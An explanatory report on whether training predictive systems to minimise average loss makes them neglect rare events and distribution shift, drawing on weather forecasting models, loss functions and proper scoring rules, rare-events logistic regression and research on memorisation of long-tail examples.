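# Does optimising predictive systems for typical cases neglect rare events and distribution shift?

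## What does optimising for the typical case mean?

A predictive system is a computer program that uses facts about a case to predict something not yet known about it. Weather services use them to forecast temperature and wind, lenders to estimate who will repay a loan, and American courts to estimate which defendants will be arrested again. A language model is also a predictive system, since its training consists largely of predicting the next word of a text. Developers build most predictive systems by machine learning, in which a program extracts the rules for forecasting from past cases. They adjust the program until its average error over those cases is as small as they can make it.

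Common cases dominate an average. Critics therefore suspect that systems optimised for average performance do well on ordinary days but badly on the days that matter most, such as during floods, market crashes and heatwaves, and that they fail once conditions change. Others think critics put too much blame on averaging. They attribute the failures to scarce data, to forecasts that give a single value where they should give probabilities, or to the way people use forecasts.

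### Training on an average

Take a town that wants to forecast the level of its river one day ahead. A developer collects past days. For each day $i$ there is an input $x_i$ (the rainfall, the wetness of the soil, the current level) and an outcome $y_i$ (the level on the following day). The model $f$ is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, and it turns an input into a forecast $f(x_i)$. A loss function $\ell$ puts a number on each error, for instance the gap in metres between the forecast and the actual level. Average loss is the mean of these numbers over all $n$ days:

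$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this quantity the empirical risk. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) presents it as a practical substitute for the risk, which is the expected loss over the whole population of cases. Developers cannot compute the risk because they do not have data on the whole population. To make the average small, the developer starts with arbitrary parameters, computes the loss on a small batch of days, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many times. In this report, "plain training" means this procedure with every case weighted equally, at $1/n$.

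The formula counts every day equally, so typical days make up most of the sum. Suppose the records cover 1,000 days, ten of them with floods. Model A misses the level by 10 cm on ordinary days and by 1 m on flood days, for an average loss of 10.9 cm. Model B misses by 9 cm on ordinary days and by 1.5 m on flood days, for an average loss of 10.4 cm. Training to minimise this average would select B, because the one centimetre gained on each of 990 ordinary days outweighs the half metre lost on each of ten flood days. In practice, this is what optimising for the typical case means. The result depends on the loss, however. If the developer squares the errors before averaging them, as many do, large misses count for far more and A has the lower average loss. Average loss therefore still includes rare cases, weighted by how often they occur and how heavily the loss penalises the misses.

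### The forecaster who always says "no flood"

The town might want only a yes-or-no forecast. If floods come on 1% of days, a system that predicts no flood every day is right 99% of the time, but it is useless because it never warns of a flood.

*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) analyses a similar case from the United States in 1884. Sergeant John Finley forecast twice a day whether tornadoes would form in each of 18 regions east of the Rocky Mountains, and claimed that 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. A critic named Gilbert replied that Finley could have reached 98.2% by forecasting "no tornado" every time, since only 51 of the 2,803 forecasts coincided with a tornado. Yet Finley's forecasts had skill, because he had warned of 28 of those 51 tornadoes, while random warnings issued equally often would have caught about two.

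Stephenson also calculated that if Finley had tossed a coin before each warning and kept the warning only on heads, he would have caught 14 tornadoes instead of 28, yet his share of correct forecasts would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%. Only 28 of his 100 warnings came true, so withdrawing one was more likely to add a correct forecast than to remove one. Counting correct forecasts treats a missed tornado and a false alarm as equally bad, although most people in a tornado's path would consider the miss worse. A trained system does not have to end up like the constant forecaster, since its output depends on its inputs and on the loss its developer chose. But someone who sees only the percentage of correct forecasts cannot tell whether it has.

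### One distribution for past and future

Developers hold back some past cases from training and measure the model's average loss on those, because the model may have memorised the cases it was trained on. A low average loss shows that the model has found patterns that hold beyond its training cases. However, the held-out days come from the same river as the training days, and usually from the same years.

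The result carries over to next year only if past and future cases are also independent draws from a single probability distribution, which fully describes which inputs occur, how often, and which outcomes follow them. Under this condition, as the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) explains, a small average loss on the training data can serve as a proxy for a small expected loss on new data. Without this condition, the guarantee no longer holds. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) attributes this to the model being optimised for one distribution and then used on another.

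How developers split their data determines whether a test can reveal this problem. If they shuffle ten years of daily river records and set aside a random fifth for testing, the training and test days share one distribution. Splitting by date gives a harder test. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) took AI weather models trained on data from 1979–2017 and tested them on 2018 and 2020, when the climate had changed. Even with a split by date, an overall average can hide how the models perform in extreme weather because, as the researchers note, extremes contribute little to it.

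### Rare events and changed conditions

The town faces two risks. A rare event may occur on the river, or conditions may change from those in the training data (distribution shift). Each risk takes more than one form.

| Term | Meaning | Example on the river |
|---|---|---|
| Tail event | An outcome far from the usual range, with low probability and often large consequences | A flood |
| Within-range extreme | A rare outcome of a kind and size that the training data contain | A flood as high as one ten years ago |
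| Record-breaking event | An outcome beyond every value in the training data for that place and season | A March flood above every earlier March level |
| Covariate shift | The mix of inputs changes, but the link from input to outcome does not | Winters grow wetter, while 40 mm of rain still raises the river as much as before |
| Concept shift | The same input comes to lead to a different outcome | A town upstream paves its fields, and 40 mm of rain now raises the river further |

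Covariate shift changes $P(X)$, the distribution of inputs, but leaves $P(Y \mid X)$, the distribution of outcomes for a given input, unchanged. Concept shift changes $P(Y \mid X)$. Names vary; *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, for example, calls a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ "semantic shift". Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition of concept shift fails when new inputs lie outside the range of the old ones. If the town has never had 200 mm of rain in one day, the records don't show how the river used to respond to such rain, so we can't tell whether its response has changed.

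A rare event can occur without any distribution shift. Rolling five sixes in a row is rare, even though the dice haven't changed. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, the essayist and former trader Taleb (2008) assumes, "generously", that the past represents the future. He still suggests 3,000 days of data to establish the frequency of an event that happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 days or more for one that happens once in 5,000. A forecaster can therefore lack data even when nothing in the world has changed. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (2024) similarly argues that disastrous surprises can arise in a completely static environment when people or systems misjudge how likely or how harmful an event is.

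Records can be broken even without distribution shift. If 39 past Julys and the coming one all belong to the same unchanging climate, each of the 40 is equally likely to be the hottest, so the coming July has a 1 in 40 chance of setting a record. An excess of records is evidence of shift. Zhang and colleagues divided the globe into grid cells and counted every value in 2020 that went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for its cell and calendar month. They found 162,751 heat records and 32,991 cold records. Many of these records are not independent, because one heatwave covers many neighbouring cells, but a stable climate should have produced roughly equal numbers of heat and cold records.

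A shift also doesn't need to involve rare events. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool for estimating the risk that defendants pose before trial, is based on 1.5 million cases from 300 American jurisdictions. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some of the places that use the tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. The tool's risk thresholds are therefore badly wrong there, and courts detain too many people, most of them ordinary defendants.

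Sometimes the data are not enough to tell a rare event from a distribution shift. In Taleb's illustration, a farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, and each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the turkey is slaughtered. The records from the first 1,000 days are equally consistent with a stable world in which disaster is rare and a world that changed overnight.

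### Three charges and a reply

Critics of average loss tend to conflate three complaints. Suppose that floods follow 30% of evenings with a certain kind of weather, and that on one such evening the town gets no warning. The system may have computed the 30% correctly but reported "no flood" because that was the most likely outcome. It may have put the chance at 3% because ten past floods were too few for it to learn what precedes one. Or it may have estimated the chance correctly for years and gone wrong after the fields upstream were paved over.

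The town gets no warning in each case, but the remedies have little in common. If the system reports only the most likely outcome, the developer can publish the probability of a flood. If the system has learned rare cases badly, it needs more data on floods or a training method that gives them more weight. If the river has changed, the developer needs records of the river as it is now. Evidence for one of these criticisms is therefore not evidence for the others.

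The same faults appear outside machine learning. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright reviewed expert judgement, statistical forecasting, prediction markets and other methods. They noted that forecasters may report only the most probable event or the mean, and that the set of similar past events is often small and may be out of date. They found fundamental weaknesses in every method, including those that involve no training or loss function.

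Taleb is the most forceful critic of how predictive systems handle rare events. He calls an improbable event with massive impact a "black swan". He objects most strongly where a few huge outcomes determine the total. For example, adding Bill Gates to a group of 1,000 people multiplies its total wealth many times over, whereas adding the heaviest person alive barely changes its total weight. Taleb holds that nobody should rely on statistics drawn from the past when outcomes behave like wealth and a decision depends on their size. His argument about sample sizes applies whichever loss function a developer chooses, so it is a stronger objection to learning from a short record than to averaging.

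Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, made black swans part of the research agenda for machine learning safety. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market movements and wiped out a trillion dollars of share value within minutes. They also note that a self-driving car may encounter a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden, printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. They wrote that petabytes of driving data had not made models robust to such scenes, and they wanted systems that could endure once-in-a-century events and adapt as their surroundings change. *Position* (2025) calls for an "antifragile" approach to AI safety and argues that further training on familiar data cannot help while a system treats black-swan states as impossible.

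Wang and colleagues criticise the goal of predictive accuracy itself. They use "predictive optimisation" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Because of seven flaws, including distribution shift, they regard such systems as illegitimate unless the developer can justify them.

The reply is most developed in weather forecasting. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies compared AI models that estimate the average of the possible outcomes with physics-based models, which compute the weather from equations of the atmosphere. A physics-based model produces one possible course of events, so it reaches extremes more readily than an average does. They instead compared AI models that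 issue probabilities with a set of physics-based runs, for heat over land in 2022, and the AI models performed better. Three days ahead, one of them, WeatherNext2, scored about a quarter better than the physics-based runs, both on temperatures overall and on whether a heat record would fall. In that test, better average performance did not mean worse performance on extremes.

Zhang and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about record-breaking weather, using AI models that give single values. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) examines whether such studies conflict because the two types of model are hard to compare fairly. Even if the defenders are right about the weather, their case may not extend to courts or banks, which lack anything like four decades of global data and make predictions about people who can change their behaviour in response.

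## Does training on past data make a system predict the likeliest outcome?

Whether a system trained on past data predicts the likeliest outcome depends on its loss function, which sets how heavily different errors are penalised. By changing the loss function, a developer can use the same records to predict the likeliest value, the average, a cautious upper estimate or a full set of probabilities. Critics often say that such systems predict whatever is most likely to happen, but this is true only for some loss functions.

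Suppose that on evenings with certain weather, a town has a 10% chance of a flood. A flood causes $100,000 of damage, and otherwise there is none. The inputs don't distinguish the evenings that end in a flood from the others, so the system has to give the same forecast, $a$, for all of them. Training selects the $a$ with the lowest average loss over those evenings.

### Which loss gives which forecast

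With squared error, the average loss is $0.9a^2 + 0.1(100-a)^2$. Forecasting 0 gives a loss of 1,000. The lowest possible loss is 900, at a forecast of 10, which is the mean damage. Squared error leads to the mean for any outcome $Y$ with mean $\mu$ and finite variance, because

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mu - a)^2$$

The variance does not depend on the forecast, and the second term vanishes when $a = \mu$.

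The forecast that minimises absolute error, the size of the miss, is the median. Raising the forecast by one unit adds one to the loss for every outcome below it and subtracts one for every outcome above it, so the loss keeps falling until half the outcomes lie on each side. The outcome is 0 on 90% of our evenings, so the best forecast is 0. It would still be 0 if a flood caused damage of 10,000, because the median doesn't depend on how far away the other outcomes are.

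Right-or-wrong scoring assigns a loss of 0 to a forecast $a$ that matches the outcome $Y$, and a loss of 1 to any other forecast. The average loss is then the probability of a mismatch, $1 - P(Y=a)$, which is smallest when $a$ is the most likely outcome. This is the loss that fits the critics' description.

Quantile loss penalises forecasts that are too high and forecasts that are too low at different rates. The 95% quantile is the lowest value that the outcome has at least a 95% chance of not exceeding. To train a system to predict it, the developer sets a penalty of 0.95 for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 0.05 for each unit by which it is too high. Suppose the outcome has a 10% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0. The average penalty is 9.5 for forecasting 0 and 4.5 for forecasting 100, so the best forecast is 100.

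| Loss | Penalty for forecast $a$ and outcome $y$ | Best forecast | Damage example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $(a-y)^2$ | Mean | 10 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert a-y \rvert$ | Median | 0 |
| Right or wrong | 0 if $a=y$, otherwise 1 | Likeliest value | 0 |
| Quantile loss at 95% | $0.05(a-y)$ if too high, $0.95(y-a)$ if too low | 95% quantile | 100 |

All of these are point forecasts, which give a single value. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) shows what can go wrong when nobody specifies which value to forecast. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price and compared three forecasters. A "statistician" knew the process behind the price and forecast its true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61, but the pessimist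 had a slightly lower absolute error, at 0.96 against 0.97. A few large values pull the mean in this market to more than twice the median, so forecasting the mean increased the statistician's absolute error. Forecasting the median would have reduced it to 0.86.

Judging forecasts by absolute percentage error pushes them down further. This measure divides the miss by the actual outcome, so the error of a positive forecast can't exceed 100% if the forecast is too low but has no limit if it is too high. A company that chooses its demand forecasts this way will tend to choose ones that are too low. Gneiting warns that the measure encourages severe underforecasts, and cites three surveys of businesses and organisations, published between 1995 and 2007, in which 44% to 52% of respondents used it.

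Right-or-wrong scoring of a continuous quantity, such as a river level, needs a tolerance because no forecast will match the level exactly. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the best forecast is the midpoint of the 10 cm band most likely to contain the outcome. This midpoint comes close to the likeliest value, but Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, prove that no loss function yields the likeliest value of such a quantity in general, even indirectly. Strictly speaking, then, developers have no loss function that would train a system to forecast the likeliest river level.

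### Scores for a whole distribution

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to each possible outcome. Developers use proper scoring rules to train or judge systems that make such forecasts. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the rule is strictly proper, any other report has a worse expected score. Lower is better for all the scores below.

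The Brier score applies to events that either happen or do not. If the forecast gives the event probability $p$, and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, then

$$\text{Brier} = (p-o)^2$$

The Brier score is squared error applied to a variable that is either 0 or 1. If the true chance of the event is $q$, a forecast of $p$ has an expected score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $p=q$. The mean minimises expected squared error, and the mean of such a variable is the probability of the event, as Gneiting notes. On our evenings, a system trained on the Brier score would therefore put the chance of a flood at 10%, even though "no flood" is nine times as likely.

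The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{LogS} = -\log f(y)$$

Here $f(y)$ is the forecast probability of the outcome $y$ or, for a continuous quantity, its probability density. The logarithmic score penalises forecasters who almost rule out an event that then occurs much more heavily than the Brier score does. If the true chance of a flood is 10%, forecasting 1% instead raises the expected Brier score from 0.090 to 0.098 and the expected logarithmic score (with natural logarithms) from 0.33 to 0.47. Forecasting 0% gives an expected Brier score of 0.100 and an infinite expected logarithmic score.

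Developers usually train yes-or-no classifiers on the logarithmic score rather than on the number of right answers. A slight change in the parameters rarely changes that number, so it gives no guide to how to adjust them. Developers also use the logarithmic score to train language models to predict the next word, but later training and the way people generate text from the models can still favour typical answers.

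For quantities, weather forecasters mostly use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). Let $F(z)$ be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most $z$. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big[F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big]^2 \, dz$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}$ equals 1 if the outcome is at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. For each $z$ the bracket contains a Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most $z$", and the integral adds these up over all thresholds. In the damage example, a forecast of 90% for 0 and 10% for 100 scores 1 if there is no flood and 81 if there is one, or 9 on average. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error. Forecasting 0 with certainty therefore costs 10 on average, 10 with certainty costs 18, and 100 with certainty costs 90. The true probabilities beat every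 single value.

Weather services usually express uncertainty through an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each describe one possible course of the weather. For an ensemble, the same score becomes

$$\text{CRPS} = D - \tfrac{1}{2}\,G$$

Here $D$ is the average distance between the ensemble's forecasts and the outcome, and $G$ is the average distance between two of its forecasts drawn at random with replacement. The formula subtracts half of $G$ from $D$, so an ensemble whose forecasts cluster around the median gets only a small reduction in its score. With nine forecasts of 0 and one of 100, $G$ is 18, and the score is again 1 without a flood and 81 with one.

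### Blurred storms

Squared error avoids the likeliest outcome, but it can favour a forecast that will never come true, a fault that is clearest on maps. Suppose a storm is equally likely to strike either of two neighbouring cells on a weather map, and wind will peak at 10 in the cell it strikes and be 0 in the other. A forecast that puts the storm in one cell has no error if it is right. If it is wrong, it is off by 10 in both cells, for a total squared error of 200. Its expected squared error is therefore 100, the same as for a forecast of no storm. Forecasting 5 in both cells gives 25 + 25 = 50 every time, so a weak storm spread over both cells scores best.

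A forecast that puts a real storm in the wrong place is penalised twice, once for missing the storm where it occurred and once for predicting it where it did not. Meteorologists call this the "double penalty". Switching to absolute error would not help. With two cells, it gives all three forecasts the same expected loss, and with three equally likely cells, forecasting no storm anywhere has the lowest expected loss.

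In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Canada's weather service work out how much blurring squared error encourages. Scale a weather variable so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let a forecast with mean 0 have standard deviation $\sigma$ and correlation $\rho$ with what happens. The expected squared error is

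$$\sigma^2 + 1 - 2\rho\sigma$$

and it is lowest at $\sigma = \rho$. If the correlation is 0.6, the best-scoring forecast shows only 60% of the real variation. It has an expected error of 0.64, while an equally well-informed forecast with realistic variation has 0.80. Small features are usually harder to predict than large ones, and everything becomes harder to predict further ahead, so a model trained this way flattens small features most and flattens them more with each day.

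The researchers saw this during the training of GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind. They tracked temperature features about 400 km across in a coarse version of the model. The model first smoothed these features away, then partly restored them as it learned to predict them. Throughout training, the strength of the features stayed close to their correlation with the real weather, as the formula implies.

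They then changed the loss so that weakening a feature no longer reduced the penalty for misplacing it, and trained the finished, full-resolution GraphCast a little further with this loss, without changing its design. In the original's five-day forecasts, features 1,250 km across had already lost a quarter of their energy, although the model's grid points are only about 28 km apart. After retraining, the forecasts were realistic down to about 160 km. These figures are not quite comparable, because the first marks where the original became too smooth and the second where the new version became too noisy, but the change was large and came from the new loss.

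For Hurricane Ian in 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km five days ahead, but the original made it unrealistically weak. Across that summer's tropical cyclones, the new version was better on intensity and no worse on position. But both versions produced realistic temperature extremes, so blurring harms forecasts of small, violent features more than forecasts of broad heatwaves.

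Other models show the same pattern. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, compared ten AI weather models and report that all those trained on squared error lose fine detail, whatever their design. A review of 73 studies by Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, finds that AI models consistently predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well but predict their intensity poorly. In work it cites on atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring heavy rain to coasts, AI models were more accurate than physics-based ones on moisture in individual grid cells, but the rivers they forecast were too small, too weak and too smooth. Record-breaking weather poses a separate difficulty because models must predict values beyond those in their training data.

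### Forecasts that could happen

Generative models avoid blurring by producing possible outcomes instead of their average. GenCast, a diffusion model also from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and repeatedly refines it into a possible state of the weather 12 hours ahead, using the current and previous states of the atmosphere. Thirty of these 12-hour steps make a 15-day forecast, and starting again from different noise gives a different forecast. In the two-cell example, about half the forecasts would show a full-strength storm on the left, and the other half would show one on the right.

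*GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Typhoon Hagibis, which hit Japan in 2019. GenCast's individual forecasts were sharp both one day and 15 days ahead. The average of 50 of them was blurry and resembled GraphCast's single forecast. Averaging also distorts wind speed. If a wind of 10 metres per second is equally likely to blow from the east or the west, the average wind is zero, even though calm is impossible. GraphCast had a large bias towards low wind speeds, and GenCast had almost none.

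Squared error blurs a forecast when a model has to cover all possible futures with a single answer, but training with it does not always cause blur. Diffusion models, for example, are trained with squared error to remove noise from weather states.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) instead trained its model AIFS-CRPS on the CRPS. The model largely shares its design with AIFS, an earlier ECMWF model trained on squared error. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) report in *AIFS-CRPS* that AIFS loses small-scale detail as the forecast runs on, while the individual forecasts of AIFS-CRPS keep realistic detail for ten days. In the two-cell example, an ensemble split evenly between the two storms has an expected CRPS of 5 over both cells, compared with 10 for either the blurred forecast or the bet. However, a CRPS computed cell by cell gives the same score to an ensemble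 in which half the forecasts show storms in both cells and half show none, so a good score in every cell does not guarantee that each map makes sense as a whole.

### Where the likeliest outcome gets in

A forecast is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives a 10% chance of flooding on each of 1,000 evenings, floods should occur on about 100 of them. Such a forecast does not favour the most likely outcome, since the probability it gives to floods reflects how often they occur.

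AI models can come close to this for ordinary weather. Price and colleagues found that the spread of GenCast's ensembles usually matched the size of its errors, as it should, and that its CRPS beat that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) reports that FGN, a later model, is also well calibrated and has a better CRPS than GenCast on 99.9% of targets. GraphCast, however, was trained to predict a single answer, and when Price and colleagues built an ensemble by running it from many slightly different starting conditions, the ensemble was still consistently overconfident.

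The bias towards the most likely outcome arises when someone reduces a good forecast to a single value, for example by publishing only "no flood". The error grows when people add such forecasts up. Over 100 independent evenings with a 10% chance of a flood, the most likely values add up to no damage, but the chance of escaping damage every evening is about 1 in 38,000. The means add up to 1,000, which is the correct expected total. But a mean of 10 could reflect frequent small losses or a rare large one, so the town cannot use it to decide which to prepare for. The probability at which the town should act depends on its costs, which accuracy scores do not include.

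A model trained with a strictly proper score can also underestimate rare outcomes, because such a score recovers the true probabilities only if the model can express them and has enough data. Suppose damage has a 10% chance of being 100 and is otherwise 0. No bell curve has this shape. The best fit by the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 30. That curve gives damage of 100 or more a chance of about 0.13% instead of 10%, and it gives negative damage a 37% chance.

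In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether more flexible models would solve this, using forecasts of wind speed three days ahead at 124 British weather stations. They trained three kinds of model on the CRPS, using 21 months of data, and checked calibration both overall and for winds above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the strongest 2.5%. The simplest model used a bell curve cut off at zero, with its centre and width set by a linear formula. It was well calibrated overall but gave too little probability to the most extreme winds. The second set the curve's centre and width with a neural network, and the third was a generative network whose forecast distribution had no fixed shape.

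The researchers trained each of the two network types 100 times, changing only the random elements of training. All 100 generative networks were miscalibrated for strong winds, so a flexible distribution shape did not ensure good calibration there. The bell-curve networks ranged from reasonably calibrated to badly wrong in the tail, but their average CRPS was nearly the same, so a developer choosing by that score could not have told which ones misjudged the strongest winds. Adding a term for extremes to the loss generally improved calibration in the tail but often made overall calibration somewhat worse.

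## Why do models learn rare cases worse than common ones?

Models learn rare cases worse than common ones for two reasons. Average loss gives rare cases little weight, so a model can have a low average loss and still be badly wrong about them. The model also has few examples of rare cases to learn from. A developer can give rare cases more weight by changing the loss, but making up for the lack of examples takes more information, either from new data or from knowledge of how rare cases arise.

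### How little weight rare cases carry

Suppose a model has an error of 50 on 0.1% of cases and an error of 1 on all the others. Its average error is

$$0.001 \times 50 + 0.999 \times 1 = 1.049$$

Cutting the error on ordinary cases by 5%, from 1 to 0.95, lowers this average by 0.04995. Cutting the error on the rare cases from 50 to 1 lowers it by only 0.049. If the model can make only one of these improvements, plain training will select the first, even though few users would notice it and the second would remove every serious failure.

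Squaring the errors would reverse this choice, as it did for river models A and B, but it doesn't always give rare cases enough weight. In *Learning Response-Statistic Shifts and Parametric Roll Episodes from Wave-Vessel Time Series*, del Águila Ferrandis (2026) trained a neural network to predict a simulated ship's motion from the waves around it. The ship was prone to parametric roll, a rare instability in which passing waves make the rolling build up abruptly. Training on squared error usually gave the best average accuracy but could underrepresent the rare large rolls. Training with losses that put more weight on large rolls represented them better but made the network somewhat less accurate on average.

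The weight of rare cases in the average error matters most when a model can't do well on both rare and common cases. If a model is flexible enough to improve on floods without getting worse on dry days, improving on either lowers the average error, and long enough training should achieve both. That may take a while, because if 0.1% of cases are rare and the developer trains on batches of 100, about nine batches in ten contain no rare case.

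A developer can often tell whether the problem is too little weight or too few examples by checking how well the model predicts the rare cases in its training data. If a flood model is wrong even about the floods it trained on, the loss may give them too little weight, or the model may be too simple. If it is right about those floods but misses new ones, it probably had too few to learn from.

### Counting rare events

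Estimating how often an event happens is the simplest thing to learn about it. If each of $n$ independent cases has a small probability $p$ of being an event, the data contain about $np$ events, and the estimated frequency has a typical relative error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

If an event has a probability of 0.001, a developer with 10,000 cases can expect ten events and a relative error of about 32% in the estimated probability. For an event with a probability of 0.1, the error would be about 3%. Reducing the rarer event's error to 10% would take 100 events, and therefore 100,000 cases.

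Forecasting is harder, because the model must also learn which conditions lead to the event. If floods follow five different kinds of weather, ten floods provide about two examples of each. Measuring the river every hour instead of every day would produce 24 times as much data but no more examples of floods.

Some records contain no example of a rare event. A flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year is absent from a 40-year record with probability $0.99^{40}$, or 0.67. If many towns each estimated the flood's frequency from such a record, about two-thirds would estimate zero. The rest would have seen at least one flood and would estimate a frequency of at least 1 in 40, which is two and a half times the true frequency. The estimates would be correct on average, but each town's would be wrong. An empty record also does not prove that the risk is low, because even if the chance were 7%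 a year, about one 40-year record in 18 would contain no flood.

### Wars and logistic regression

Having few events can also distort the probabilities that a model gives. Logistic regression, a standard method for forecasting yes-or-no events, turns a risk factor $x$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{event}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x)}}$$

Training chooses $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ to give the best average logarithmic score. *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) showed that this method can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events. One of its example datasets had an entry for each pair of countries in each year since the Second World War, and the two countries were at war in only 1,042 of the 303,814 entries (0.34%).

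To see where the bias comes from, suppose the data contain only five wars. The many peaceful pairs of countries cover almost the full range of risk at which peace occurs, but the five wars cover only part of the range at which war occurs. The least risky of the five was probably riskier than the least risky war that could have happened, so the model sets the boundary between peace and war too high and underestimates the probability of war.

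For a simple case in which $\beta_1$ is already known, King and Zeng give a rough formula for the bias in $\beta_0$:

$$\frac{\bar{\pi}-0.5}{n\,\bar{\pi}(1-\bar{\pi})}$$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average probability of the event. When events are rare, the bias is close to minus one divided by twice the number of events. With 20 events, it lowers the estimated odds by about 2.5%, whether they come from 1,000 cases or 100,000. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, also argues that the number of events matters, not their percentage. He considers 20 events in 1,000 cases a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 perfectly adequate. He told a reader who had two events among 214 cases that nothing useful could be done.

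King and Zeng identified a second error in the same direction. Researchers usually put their best estimates of $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ into the formula as if they were certain. Suppose the best estimate of $\beta_0+\beta_1x$ is −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%, but the true value is equally likely to be −5 or −3. Those values give probabilities of 0.7% and 4.7%, which average 2.7%. In simulations with 20,000 cases, correcting both errors changed the estimated probability by up to 1.8 percentage points at some values of the risk factor, which is a large change given that only 0.15% of the cases were events.

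However, logistic regression's average predicted probability over the training data equals the share of events in those data, so it does not underestimate the risk in every case. In King and Zeng's simulations, the estimate of $\beta_0$ was too low and the estimate of $\beta_1$ was too high, so the model got the total risk right but distributed it wrongly among the cases.

Most of the information turned out to be in the records of wars. Researchers could keep every war and a small random sample of the pairs of countries at peace, correct for the sampling, and discard nearly 300,000 entries with little effect on their conclusions. They would presumably have learned little more about war from another 300,000 peaceful pairs.

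### Learning from a single example

Some kinds of case appear only once in the training data. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, might include just one picture of a certain species in flight. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) asks whether a model should learn from such an example or ignore it as a possible fluke. He studies rare kinds of input rather than extreme outcomes. He says a model memorises an example's label if it gets the label right when the example is in the training data but would probably get it wrong if that example were left out.

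Feldman proves that a model must memorise some single examples to come close to the lowest possible error, provided that two conditions hold. First, the frequencies must be long-tailed, which means that many rare kinds together make up a substantial share of all cases. Second, the other examples must not reveal the correct label. In its simplest form, where every label in the data is correct, the theorem states that

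$$\text{error} \ge \text{lowest possible error} + \tau_1 \times \text{number of single examples the model gets wrong}$$

where all the quantities are averages over possible datasets, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared exactly once. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A model that fails to fit them has an error about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible, which is about 15% if there are ten equally common labels.

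Some of these single examples are useless because they belong to kinds so rare that another case may never appear. Others belong to kinds that make up about one case in 50,000, and memorising them improves later predictions. A single example isn't enough to tell the two sorts apart, so the model has to memorise both.

Minimising average loss doesn't necessarily mean neglecting rare cases. Each rare kind of bird hardly affects the average, but together they affect it so much that a model can't minimise it without fitting them. A model may still neglect floods, because even all the floods together can make up a tiny share of the average loss.

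Experiments support the theory. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found that removing memorised examples from the training data made image classifiers significantly less accurate. They also found pairs of unusual, similar-looking images, one in the training data and one in the test data, where removing the training image made the model much worse at classifying the test image. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorisation can also help models handle new combinations of rare features. But the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation can make a model worse if many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how well some of the theory applies to typical datasets.

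If fitting single examples matters, limiting a model's ability to memorise should reduce its accuracy most on rare kinds of example. Feldman uses this to explain why accuracy falls most for less common groups when a model is compressed or trained under strict privacy rules, which prevent it from depending heavily on any one example. In one comparison he cites, a model trained under such rules read 82.7% of house-number digits correctly, compared with 92.8% for the same model trained without them.

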